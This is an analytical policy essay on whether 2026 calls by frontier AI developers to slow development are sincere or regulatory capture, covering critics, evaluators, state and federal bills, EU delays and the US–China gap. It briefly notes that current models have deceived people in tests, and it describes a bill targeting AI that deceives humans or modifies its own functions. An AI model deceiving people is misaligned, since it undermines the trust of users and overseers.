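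Lenta.ru's *Страх перед темпами развития ИИ связали с саморекламой OpenAI и Anthropic* (2026) reports that Michael Burry, the investor famous for betting against the American housing market before 2008, thinks the two companies' warnings of an apocalypse are advertising. Both plan to sell shares to the public, and he accuses them of using the warnings to raise their own price while seeking valuations in the trillions. The blogger Rod Trent calls existential risk Anthropic's marketing department in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (2026).

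The timing of Amodei's essay invites suspicion, because observers expected Anthropic to file within days to raise $100 billion at a valuation of $2 trillion. But investors would be paying mostly for growth, and a promise to improve the product more slowly is unlikely to attract them. Olson reports that global markets dipped on the Monday after the four developers spoke up. The advertising theory works only if investors take "dangerous" to mean "powerful" and don't believe the promise to slow down.

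Some Chinese commentators treat the whole dispute as theatre. In 虎嗅网's *五个男人的一台“AI末日”戏* (2026), whose title means roughly "Five men in an 'AI doomsday' play", the commentator Haoran finds a selfish motive for everyone involved:

- Amodei wants to strengthen Anthropic's reputation for safety, and with it the share price.
- Altman needs a respectable reason to delay OpenAI's own listing, because the company is losing money and growing more slowly than Anthropic.
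- Musk's company is behind, so a slowdown would help it catch up. It had just finished the first stage of training its Grok 4.8 model when he endorsed one.
- Huang needs spending on data centres to keep growing.
- Trump wanted to dismiss public anger about data centres and electricity prices before the midterm elections.

Haoran's list is fairer than most because Haoran is equally suspicious of a slowdown's opponents. It also shows a weakness in this way of arguing. Sacks and Gurley think a slowdown would preserve the leaders' advantage, while Haoran thinks it would help Musk catch up with them, and the same slowdown can't do both. If self-interest explains a company's support equally well whether it is ahead or behind, its support is not evidence of self-interest.

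### Open models and control by a few companies

Advocates of open models worry more specifically that a slowdown could force some American companies to buy from the frontier developers that asked for it. Chinese start-ups make most of the best open-weight models, and these American companies use them to save money and to avoid depending on a frontier developer that might one day become a competitor. Olson notes that the United States might restrict Chinese models if China stayed out of a slowdown.

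Erick Erickson, a conservative columnist, argues in The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) that Meta has the most to lose, since it also releases open models. He estimates that open models are about four months behind the best closed ones and says the gap will close unless the government preserves it. A slowdown that bound only Anthropic and OpenAI would close it faster. His argument only works if the rules also bind the companies that are catching up, and Amodei did call on governments to require other frontier developers to match Anthropic's commitment to outside evaluators.

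Erickson also follows the money behind the safety movement. Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz both invested in Anthropic and both fund groups that want stricter rules for AI. Erickson gets one detail wrong, since it was Tallinn and not Moskovitz who led Anthropic's first large funding round. The overlap is real, but both men were paying for work on AI risk years before Anthropic existed, so they can't have started in order to protect it. (Erickson says that Claude, Anthropic's own model, wrote nearly all of the column and concluded that the evidence looked like a campaign for regulatory capture. A model that someone has asked to connect such threads will usually connect them.)

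Satya Nadella's objection is milder, because he accepts pacing and only rejects leaving it to a few companies. Microsoft has interests on both sides, since it owns a large stake in OpenAI but also sells its cloud customers access to many other developers' models. His worry can be valid even if nobody is acting in bad faith, because a company that sincerely fears catastrophe could still end up with far too much power over how everyone else builds AI.

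### The version from the left

Karpf believes Amodei means what he says, but describes the plan as "a series of proposals that all benefit Anthropic" and expects the company to revise any proposals that get in its way. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse".

These critics sound like Sacks but want nearly the opposite. Sacks fears that the developers will get a regulator that shuts out competitors, while Karpf fears that they will regulate themselves and so avoid a real regulator. Karpf cites the view of Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden, that the agency could already do much more to hold AI companies liable for harm.

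Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge developed an academic version of Karpf's worry in *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025), a year before Amodei's essay. They argue that companies use protective technology to influence the law. Some techniques, such as federated learning, help a company avoid existing rules. The model learns from data that never leaves users' devices, so the company can argue that laws on collecting personal data do not apply. Other practices, such as safety evaluations, content moderation and open-source releases, change what regulators pay attention to. Once companies have built an elaborate system of voluntary tests, officials tend to discuss how to improve those tests instead of writing rules.

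Yew and Judge describe what safety practices can do for a company, which is easier to establish than why the company adopted them. An evaluation may catch a dangerous model and also discourage legislation. Their argument applies well to Amodei's evaluators while the scheme is voluntary, but less well once a law requires it. It also applies to the open-model camp, because they list open releases among the practices companies can use to steer regulators.

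### Reasons to think the concern is sincere

Defenders of the developers say that exempting small companies would answer the argument about fixed costs. California's SB 53 already reserves its heaviest duties for frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Ball warns that thresholds based on a model's characteristics go out of date. As frontier models advance, a fixed limit starts to cover smaller companies, while some thresholds missed the first reasoning models even though these were plainly at the frontier. He would rather regulate companies than models. A revenue threshold does that, but someone still has to set it, and large companies will lobby over the number.

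Another answer is that competitors with opposed interests signed on. Altman and Musk had fought each other in court, and Altman had mocked Anthropic for, in effect, building a bomb and then selling shelters. Yet *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) quotes a reply in which Altman promised to match Anthropic's access for outside evaluators. This is evidence against the theory that the plan serves Anthropic alone, but much weaker evidence against the charge of a cartel. Cartels consist of rivals with a common interest, and all four developers would benefit if nobody else reached the frontier.

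The more than 1,200 employees who signed the July statement are better evidence that the call is sincere, especially those at Meta, whose chief executive disagrees with them. Many employees own shares, so they might also profit from regulatory capture, but an individual engineer gains almost nothing from signing a letter and risks annoying their employer. Scientists with no stake in any developer have made the same request since 2023, so the idea did not begin as a sales strategy, though companies could still exploit it.

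Ball adds that technology companies have rarely lobbied for barriers to entry. Most of the spending by Meta, Andreessen Horowitz and their allies fits that, since it went towards campaigning for fewer rules. But Facebook advertised for new internet regulations in 2021, and small competitors suspected that Facebook could afford to comply more easily than they could. The licensing that Altman requested in 2023 is also a very clear example of the kind of barrier to entry Stigler described. Altman had turned against the idea by 2025, however, even though OpenAI then had more competitors that licensing could have shut out.

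### Testing the September proposals for capture

A sincere company and a cynical one may ask for the same thing, so the details of the request are more informative than the motives people attribute to it.

| Question | Answer that suggests capture | Answer that suggests sincere concern |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who is exempt? | Hardly anyone, so small or open developers face rules they cannot meet | Everyone except developers at the frontier |
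| Who runs the tests? | People whom the developers choose, pay or later hire | A body that the developers cannot choose or dismiss |
| Do the companies seek antitrust relief? | Yes, broadly, for agreements that they design themselves | Only narrowly, or they ask for a law that sets the limits |
| Whom do the limits bind most? | Smaller or later competitors | The companies that propose them |

The proposals do fairly well on exemptions. Amodei addresses each of his three steps to frontier companies or governments, so a start-up building an ordinary product would have nothing to do. However, his outline gives no threshold, and much depends on where lawmakers set it. OpenAI's proposal is harder to judge. On 21 September it called for international technical standards led by the United States, according to Mills (2026) in *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*. These standards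 could apply to a handful of companies or to everyone.

The choice of evaluator is the weakest part of the plan. Amodei suggested METR, a non-profit that tests AI models and investigated the attack on Hugging Face. Sacks says METR is "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". Olson adds that many safety organisations employ people who used to work for AI developers and accept free use of those companies' models. Karpf also sees a problem with pay. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. He argues that evaluators who earn a fifth of that will eventually apply for those jobs, and that somebody must be funding any who earn the same. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books.

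Amodei cites the supervisors whom some regulators place inside banks as a precedent. Karpf replies that they are there only because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. Amodei does want governments to require evaluators at other frontier companies, which would supply some of that compulsion, but Anthropic's own commitment was voluntary. Close ties to Anthropic would most obviously make METR too lenient towards Anthropic. To show that the scheme would shut out competitors, the critics would need evidence that METR treats those competitors more harshly.

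Musk and Ball have proposed other ways to choose evaluators. Musk suggested that leading developers, including his own company, test one another's models before release. Competitors would have a strong incentive to find faults, and some incentive to invent them. Ball would have the government license several competing private bodies to certify developers. Certification would protect developers from lawsuits over their customers' misuse, which would remove some of the liability that Sacks relies on.

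Anthropic did seek help with antitrust law. Erickson quotes Amodei as wanting the government to "mediate or at least enable these discussions" and considers this the best evidence for Sacks's case, but a company that sincerely wanted to slow down would also have to ask for this help. Felstead explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026) that American courts normally weigh the benefits of an agreement between competitors against its harms. But they condemn agreements to restrict output without considering any justification, and a joint pause closely resembles such an agreement. The features that would make a pause work, such as firm commitments, verification and penalties for cheating, would also help a plaintiff prove that the companies had an agreement.

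The important question, then, is how much antitrust relief the companies want. Felstead opposes a general exemption but favors a narrow, conditional one. He thinks the cleanest solution is a law that requires developers to stop at specified levels of capability, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy. The antitrust lawyer Evan Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that companies already have more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. Mills reports that Senators Banks and Schiff introduced a bill in July to let developers share information about threats. As Mills describes it, the bill's exemption is too narrow to cover an agreement on the speed of development.

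Amodei's September wording falls somewhere between a waiver and a law. In November he proposed legislation that would include speed limits to prevent AI from taking over its own development completely. A company that only wanted permission to collude would have little reason to ask for limits that a court could enforce against it, unless it expected to write those limits itself.

The September text gives critics grounds to doubt that the limits bind Anthropic most. The company committed itself only to admitting evaluators, which reduces its privacy but doesn't slow it down. Amodei also promised that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Sacks presumably reads that as an admission of self-interest. But anyone trying to get competitors to slow down together would have to offer the same assurance, since no company will agree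 to terms that make it lose its position.

Karpf and others consider Anthropic the current leader, so a limit on using AI to build better AI would probably hurt it more than most of its competitors. Strict liability would be another real sacrifice. Erickson complains that Amodei's essay leaves out product liability, and he is right that liability costs a company more as its products do more harm, while the cost of an audit stays much the same as the company grows.

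## Did the campaigns fight a pause or ordinary regulation?

The campaigns mostly fought ordinary regulation. Of the main bills, orders and laws that AI companies lobbied on between 2024 and 2026, only Bernie Sanders's September 2026 bill would have forced developers to stop training frontier models. Two state bills could have kept a dangerous model off the market, and a Senate draft would have given the federal government that power. The rest required reports and audits, or concerned which government may make the rules.

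| Measure | Strongest demand on frontier developers | Would it slow training? | Status in early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SB 1047, California, 2024 | No release of a model that poses an unreasonable risk of disaster | Only indirectly | Governor vetoed it |
| Moratorium on state AI laws, 2025 | None | No | Senate removed it, 99–1 |
| SB 53, California, 2025 | Publish a safety plan and report serious incidents | No | In force |
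| RAISE Act, New York, as passed in 2025 | No release of a model that poses an unreasonable risk of disaster | Only indirectly | A weaker version replaced it |
| RAISE Act, as signed | Much like SB 53, with faster incident reports | No | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| Executive order on state laws, December 2025 | None | No | Signed, but it cannot cancel a state law |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 draft | Audits twice a year | Hardly | Not law |
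| SB 315, Illinois, 2026 | Yearly independent audits | Hardly | Signed in July |
| Senate draft, September 2026 | Government may block unsafe models | Only indirectly | Not law |
| Sanders–Casar bill, September 2026 | Stop advanced development until federal rules exist | Yes | Not law |
| EU delay of parts of the AI Act, 2026 | None | No | In force |

### SB 1047 and the power to block a release

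State senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 came closer to a slowdown than any AI safety law a state has adopted since. It covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and more than $100 million to train, a size that no released model was known to have reached. Before training started, the developer had to protect the model against theft, write a safety plan and be able to shut the model down completely. It then had to assess whether the model could cause or materially help to cause a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or a cyberattack doing at least $500 million of damage. If the risk was unreasonable, the developer could keep training and testing the model but could not release it or use it commercially. Outside auditors would check each developer every year from 2026.

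So the bill would not have stopped a training run. It might have slowed the next one, but only if a model failed the test, since a company that can't sell its newest model has less money to train a successor.

OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz opposed SB 1047, California state senator Scott Wiener's AI safety bill. Jason Kwon of OpenAI wrote to Wiener that the bill would "slow the pace of innovation" and drive engineers out of California, and that the federal government should handle the risks it addressed instead. Opponents also objected that developers can't control what other people do with an open model after its release.

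Anthropic asked for amendments instead, and in August 2024 Wiener accepted several of them. He dropped criminal penalties for lying to the state about safety and a planned state agency for frontier models. The amended bill no longer let the attorney general sue over careless safety practices before any harm had happened, though a court could still order a developer to stop something dangerous. Amodei then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs". Elon Musk supported it too. Both houses passed the bill by large majorities, but Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024.

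### Why the veto is weak evidence that lobbying works

Newsom vetoed the bill, as companies had asked, but he might have done so anyway. He vetoed about one in six bills that reached him that year, most of them unrelated to AI. California relies heavily on taxes from the technology industry, so its governor has reason to protect the industry even without lobbying. Prominent scientists, Hollywood actors and employees of the developers also lobbied him to sign the bill.

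When he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom wrote that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. This was hardly the industry's argument, since few companies had asked him for a law that covered more models. But a year later he signed SB 53, which also starts at 10^26 operations, so this can't have been his whole reason. SB 53 lacks the ban on risky releases and the liability attached to it, which were the parts of SB 1047 that companies disliked most. Companies may have persuaded him to oppose those parts, but it is just as consistent with the evidence that he had never liked them.

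Showing that lobbying caused the veto would require evidence of what Newsom would have done without it, such as a staff member's account that he planned to sign until a particular meeting. The August amendments are much better evidence of influence, because Anthropic had set out its requests in a public letter, which anyone can compare with the bill before and after it was amended.

Counting only vetoes can also miss lobbyists' successes, because legislators who expect a fight may never introduce a strict bill.

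### SB 53 and the missing audits

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics for advice, and in June 2025 they recommended transparency, incident reporting and checks by outsiders. Wiener built SB 53 on their work. It requires large frontier developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and a report on each new frontier model before releasing it. They must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. They must also send California summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use only internally. The penalty for a violation can reach $1 million.

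None of this limits how large or capable a model may be. California can fine a developer for breaking its own published plan, so the state could enforce a promise in that plan to pause at some danger threshold. But the developer could revise the plan to remove that promise, as long as it published the new version and explained the change.

Trade associations opposed the bill, while Anthropic endorsed it in September 2025. The legislature made two changes that companies could welcome. Shortly before the final vote, it removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. It also included a narrow version of the exemption OpenAI had requested, which lets California accept a suitable federal standard for incident reports in place of its own. The exemption does not cover the bill's publication duties.

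Newsom signed SB 53, a mild law, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. Transformer's *The AI midterm races to watch* reports that many of Leading the Future's backers despise Wiener for his work on both SB 1047 and SB 53. This suggests that they objected to more than the power to block a release, which SB 53 did not include.

### The two versions of the RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December on condition that the legislature rewrite it, and the legislature changed it substantially early in 2026.

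| | As passed in June 2025 | As signed, with the agreed changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who has the main duties | Developers that have spent over $100 million on computing power to train frontier models | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million |
| Release of dangerous models | Forbidden if there is an unreasonable risk of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | No ban |
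| Safety plan | Required, in the bill's own terms | Required, closely following SB 53 |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Largest penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for repeat violations | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Who oversees it | Attorney general | Attorney general and a new office in the state's financial regulator |

The RAISE Act's ban on dangerous releases was the only part that might have held back a frontier model, and it was removed. The AI Alliance, whose members include Meta and IBM, had called the bill "unworkable", and Leading the Future had chosen its Assembly sponsor, Alex Bores, as its first target. In December, Transformer described Hochul as trying to turn the bill into another SB 53. She did not entirely succeed, because the sponsors kept the 72-hour deadline and secured the new office.

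Nearly all of the changes favoured developers, which suggests that the industry had some influence. But they may also have been a response to President Trump's order against state AI laws, which he signed on 11 December, about a week before Hochul settled the terms. A governor who expected a federal lawsuit had good reason to copy a law that California had already adopted. Both pressures favoured the same changes, and the order was itself partly the result of industry lobbying, so their effects would be hard to separate even with full access to Hochul's files.

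### Illinois and Leading the Future's reversal

In 2026 Illinois adopted the audit requirement that California had removed. SB 315 requires independent auditors to examine frontier developers' safety practices every year, according to Edinger's *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight* (2026). The legislature passed it with broad support. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July and complained that many in Congress were "captive to special interests", according to Dougherty's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026).

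An audit checks whether a developer follows its safety practices, but doesn't decide whether the developer may train or release a model. SB 315 would therefore hardly slow development unless auditors found problems that the company took time to fix.

OpenAI first supported an Illinois bill that would have shielded AI companies from liability. Transformer reports that after employees told the company they were disappointed, it dropped the bill and endorsed the much stricter SB 315. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, calls the company's strategy "reverse federalism", in which states pass similar laws that then become the model for a federal one. OpenAI named the California, New York and Illinois laws as possible models.

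This helps to explain why Leading the Future endorsed the RAISE Act after spending millions against Bores. It endorsed the signed version, which no longer let the state forbid a release. That version also closely resembled SB 53, so the network's complaint about a "patchwork" of state laws was weaker. And if the states' laws become the national standard, supporting them is another way to get the single national rule the network wanted from preemption.

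The network's donors probably mattered as well. OpenAI had changed its mind about state laws, while Andreessen Horowitz apparently had not. Transformer suggests the network was trying to satisfy both by speaking more favorably about some state laws while still spending on candidates who oppose strict ones.

Attacking a law's sponsor while accepting the law can be rational. Bores was running for Congress, where he could have written a stricter law, and legislators in other states were watching what happened to him. So the campaign against him was never simply an attempt to get rid of the RAISE Act, let alone to prevent a pause, which the act did not propose.

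### Overriding the states

The industry's largest effort in Washington was over preemption. The House of Representatives passed the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws by a single vote in May 2025, as part of a budget bill. It would have barred states from enforcing nearly any law that specifically regulated AI, including laws about deepfakes and automated hiring, without putting federal rules in their place. The *Financial Times* reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were urging the Senate to keep it. Amodei argued against it in the *New York Times*.

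Some of the world's most powerful companies wanted the moratorium. Senators tried to save it by tying it to federal broadband money and then by halving its length, but on 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it. Most of the opposition had little to do with frontier AI. Republican governors defended their states' authority, 40 state attorneys general wrote in protest, and Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee worried about the moratorium's effects on children and country musicians.

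Trump signed his executive order in December, after Congress had refused a second time. It created a team in the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, told the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome ones, and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states with such laws. It also called for a draft federal law that would leave in place certain state rules on matters such as child safety. Leicht, in *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics*, describes the order as a promise by David Sacks that his allies in Congress then had to fulfil, because only legislation could properly override the states. Illinois passed its law less than six months later despite the threat.

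The White House's framework for that legislation, published in March 2026, again focused on preempting state laws. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Coming AI Backlash* says state lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025, ranging from simple disclosure rules to bans on new data centres. So only a small part of what the industry wanted to override concerned frontier safety.

In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, offered a compromise. GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) describes a three-year override of state laws on AI development. In exchange, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind would undergo two audits a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Illinois requires only one a year. For those four companies,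 the 269-page draft might have been stricter than the state laws it would have overridden.

House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, and unions and consumer groups objected to losing state protections. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group complained the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

By then some executives had begun to want formal rules. In the first half of 2026 the Trump administration had put export controls on Anthropic and managed the launch of OpenAI's latest model. *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that executives at frontier companies told Politico this improvised oversight did more damage than anything President Biden had proposed. So a company may want a federal law because it would be predictable, even if it isn't weak.

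The next draft went much further. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Senate negotiators in September were considering a duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block unsafe models, along with preemption of state laws. Preemption would then have come with limits on unsafe models, which California's governor had vetoed and New York's had removed. It would be unfair to accuse a developer that supported this draft of wanting no rules at all. Neither the House draft nor the Senate one had become law by early December 2026.

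### The bill that would force a pause

Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, unveiled their bill on 23 September 2026. It would permanently ban superintelligence, which it defines as a system that exceeds human cognitive ability or could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Development of the most advanced AI would stop until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence wrote safety rules. After that, developers of such AI would have to submit their plans before developing a system and get approval before deploying it. Some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison, according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026).

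This would certainly slow frontier training, probably for years, because Congress would first have to create a department, which would then have to write its rules. The bill sets no deadline for ending the pause, so a slow or hostile administration could prolong it by not finishing this work.

The bill might also ban some things that developers already sell. Casar highlighted a prohibition on "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists as an AI's capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive humans, or modify its own functions. Current models have deceived people in tests, so unless the new department read "deceive" narrowly, it could find that the ban covered ordinary chatbots. Casar said the bill would not pause all AI and that he was excited about medical breakthroughs.

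Several employees of AI companies endorsed it. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that "we shouldn't be playing such games". The Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns for safeguards, praised the sponsors but wanted "a more measured approach".

The industry's response is harder to document. Casar said some people, including some in the technology industry, had objected to a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. Roll Call notes that the bill would require the new department to work with the State Department on agreements to ban superintelligence, but the domestic pause would not wait for them. Lobbying reports will show little before January 2027, when companies file for the fourth quarter, because the bill appeared a week before the third quarter ended.

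In any case, the industry had little need to campaign against the bill. Cappelletti thought it was unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress that had struggled to agree on much milder rules, and Trump opposed outside control of AI development. It had not passed by early December. If it fails, that will be even weaker evidence of lobbying's power than Newsom's veto, because the bill never had the votes.

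### Delaying the EU's AI Act

In Europe, the companies wanted to pause the EU's AI Act. The Act, passed in 2024, has separate rules for "high-risk" uses, such as sorting job applications or identifying people by their faces, and for general-purpose models. Only the rules for general-purpose models are aimed at frontier developers. They require the makers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents.

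Meta asked the European Commission to "first pause the implementation and enforcement" of the EU's AI Act as a whole. The Computer & Communications Industry Association wanted a delay until at least 12 months after the relevant guidance or standards existed, and DigitalEurope, another trade association, asked for the same delay for the high-risk rules. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *How Big Tech shaped the EU’s roll-back of digital rights* (2026) prints these requests beside the Commission's proposals. European companies also sought a delay. In July 2025 the heads of 46 companies, including Airbus and the French developer Mistral, asked for a two-year delay that would also have covered general-purpose models. The US government also lobbied against the voluntary code of practice for those models, according to Verdict's *EU AI Act delays* (2025).

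In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying many of the high-risk rules from August 2026 to December 2027 (Cyprus Mail, *EU to delay high risk AI rules until 2027*, 2025). The European Parliament approved the final text in June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2026). The high-risk rules for AI inside regulated products, such as machinery, now start in August 2028, a year later than planned.

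But the amendments do not suspend or defer the duties on general-purpose models, according to *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*, by the law firm Steptoe. Those duties have applied since August 2025, and the EU could enforce them from August 2026. So the campaign won a delay of 12 to 16 months for other kinds of AI but changed nothing for frontier training, which those duties do not limit.

The official reason for the delay was that the EU was not ready. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) states that technical standards and national regulators were late, which made compliance harder than expected. The standards were indeed late. The bodies writing them missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), whose timeline Parliament's research service has since updated. Companies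 could fairly complain about having to meet standards that did not exist, and a regulator might have agreed to wait even without any lobbying.

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which both campaign against corporate influence, argue that the close match between the requests and the proposals shows Big Tech's influence. The match does show that the Commission gave companies much of what they wanted. But the final law departs from the requests in some ways. It sets fixed dates that apply even if the standards are still missing, and it adds a ban on AI tools that make sexual images of people without their consent. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, instead argues that the act regulates too much, and that the changes are mostly cosmetic and only gave Brussels more time.

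### How often lobbying changes the law

The best-known attempt to measure this is *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), by the political scientist Frank Baumgartner and four colleagues. They drew a random sample of 98 issues on which people were lobbying in Washington, interviewed more than 300 of those involved and followed each issue for about four years. Policy did not change at all on roughly 60% of the issues, but when it did change, it tended to change a lot.

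The researchers compared the two sides' lobbying budgets, campaign donations, staff and memberships, and found that these resources correlated only weakly with success. One reason is that rich organisations often oppose each other or share a side with poor ones, so the two sides' totals are more even than a list of the biggest spenders suggests. Another is that existing law already reflects earlier contests, so a wealthy industry that won years ago only has to keep the law as it is, which is much easier than changing it. The finding therefore does not mean that money has no influence.

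It fits Congress's treatment of AI rather well. Companies that wanted to stop states from regulating AI needed Congress to change the law, and they failed in July 2025, in December 2025 and, so far, in 2026. Sanders also needs Congress to change the law, and he has made no progress. If Congress still doesn't act, developers will avoid a federal pause but remain subject to state regulation.

The states and Brussels fit the theory less well. California, New York and Illinois all passed new laws over the objections of at least part of the industry, and the EU postponed rules it had already adopted. Baumgartner's group studied only Washington, where a bill can be blocked at many stages. In each of the three states, one party held both houses and the governor's office, so opponents had fewer chances to block a bill. These cases are also famous fights rather than a random sample, so they can illustrate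 the theory but can't really test it.

Lobbyists seem to have more success changing a bill's wording than stopping it. SB 53 lost its audit requirement and the RAISE Act lost its release ban, but both became law. A study that records only whether policy changed would count each law as a defeat for its opponents, even though the companies' lawyers were probably pleased with the changes.

### Comments to regulators

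In February 2025 the White House invited comments on its planned AI Action Plan. OpenAI proposed that developers who worked voluntarily with the federal government should get relief from state AI laws, and Google also asked for preemption. The plan, published that July, said federal agencies should consider a state's AI rules when awarding AI-related money. This partly met the companies' requests, but Congress was debating the moratorium on state AI laws in the same months and the administration already favoured fewer rules, so nobody can say how much the companies' comments influenced the plan.

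In a November 2026 study, Tran and colleagues examined what evidence commenters give regulators, not whether those comments changed any rule. The earlier research they review is divided on whether comments change rules. The first studies found little sign that business comments carried special weight. Later ones, with more data, found that agencies do respond to comments and that well-funded commenters, especially businesses, have a disproportionate effect on final rules. But Love's study of 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023 found that about two-thirds of the comments agencies cited led to no change in the binding text. Love argues that agencies often cite comments from well-resourced groups, even ones they reject, to protect themselves in court.

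Tran and colleagues also found that individual businesses mostly cited websites. In comments of the same length, trade associations cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of businesses, and government documents at more than twice the rate. A reader who looked only at comments signed by OpenAI or Meta would therefore miss some of the industry's best-documented arguments. This matters especially for preemption, because whether a state may regulate a national market is largely a legal question.

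Comments have so far mattered less to frontier AI than bills have. Many of the 40 proceedings in the study were requests for information, not proposed rules, and no federal agency has a general power to approve or halt model training. If Congress creates that power, as either the Senate draft or the Sanders bill would require, companies will be able to contest each definition and threshold through comments long after the vote on the law.

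## Would slowing down hand the lead to China?

Most of the rules that companies fought would hardly have affected the race with China. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that American developers have about ten times as much computing power as their Chinese competitors, and that concrete safety demands would set the Americans back 1–2%. A 2% loss would reduce their advantage from 10 times to 9.8 times.

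The China argument is much more serious against a real slowdown, though the evidence for its premises is uneven.

### How big the lead is

Estimates from 2026 range from almost nothing to nine months, partly because they measure different things.

The smallest estimates of America's lead compare models' scores. Stanford University's AI Index, which Rogelberg (2026) covered for *Fortune*, uses Arena, a website where people see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. In March the best American model scored 1,503 and the best Chinese one 1,464, a gap of 2.7%, according to ciw.news' *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S*. That percentage means very little, because Arena scores work like chess ratings and have no natural zero. Adding 1,000 points to every score would shrink the percentage without changing any votes. The 39-point difference is more informative.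 It implies that voters would prefer the American model about 56% of the time. But many voters ask everyday questions that don't need a frontier model.

ChinaTechNews.com (2026), in *China narrows the AI gap with the US*, reported that Bloomberg Intelligence, a research firm, put the performance gap between US and Chinese AI at 6% in June, down from 9% in May and an average of 10–15% over the previous year. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (China Daily, 2026) put the gap at around 3% in October. The Chinese state owns China Daily, but the lower figure may simply be a later one from the same series.

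The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmark results into one index and measures how many months Chinese models take to reach a score that an American model has already reached. Separately, it found that open-weight models trailed closed ones by four months on average in early 2026. That comparison isn't between countries, but most of the best open models are Chinese. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported the most recent estimate in late November, a forecast that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind because of export controls and a crackdown on copying from American models.

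| Source of the estimate | Period | Gap | What it compares |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stanford AI Index | March 2026 | 2.7% | Users' votes between pairs of answers |
| Bloomberg Intelligence | June 2026 | 6% | Model performance |
| China Daily | October 2026 | About 3% | Performance of the top models |
| Epoch AI, by country | 2023 to late 2025 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 | Time taken to match a score on a combined index |
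| Epoch AI, open and closed models | Early 2026 | 4 months on average | The same index, regardless of country |
| Ahmed | Forecast, November 2026 | Up to 9 months | Expected delay behind competitors |

Even a gap in months depends on how one counts. Suppose a Chinese model scores 150 in October, and American models scored 148 in February and 153 in May. The gap is eight months counting from February and five counting from May. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 prefers to fit a smooth line through each country's results and measure the distance between the lines. All these comparisons leave out models that developers are still testing internally.

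The United States probably leads by several months, but nobody knows the margin well enough to plan a slowdown around it. It is also unclear whether the lead is growing or shrinking. The gap in scores narrowed during 2026, but Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reported in April that Tang Jie, who runs the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, had said the gap might be widening.

### How China has responded

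Beijing called the appeal for a slowdown in Amodei's September essay "fearmongering" from a "Cold War playbook", and a foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that confrontation would "serve no one's interests", according to *Pacing The Frontier* (Collins, 2026). But the same essay also urged Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them, and to stop Chinese companies from using such chips remotely in other countries (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). Beijing's response therefore doesn't show how it would answer an offer to slow down on equal terms.

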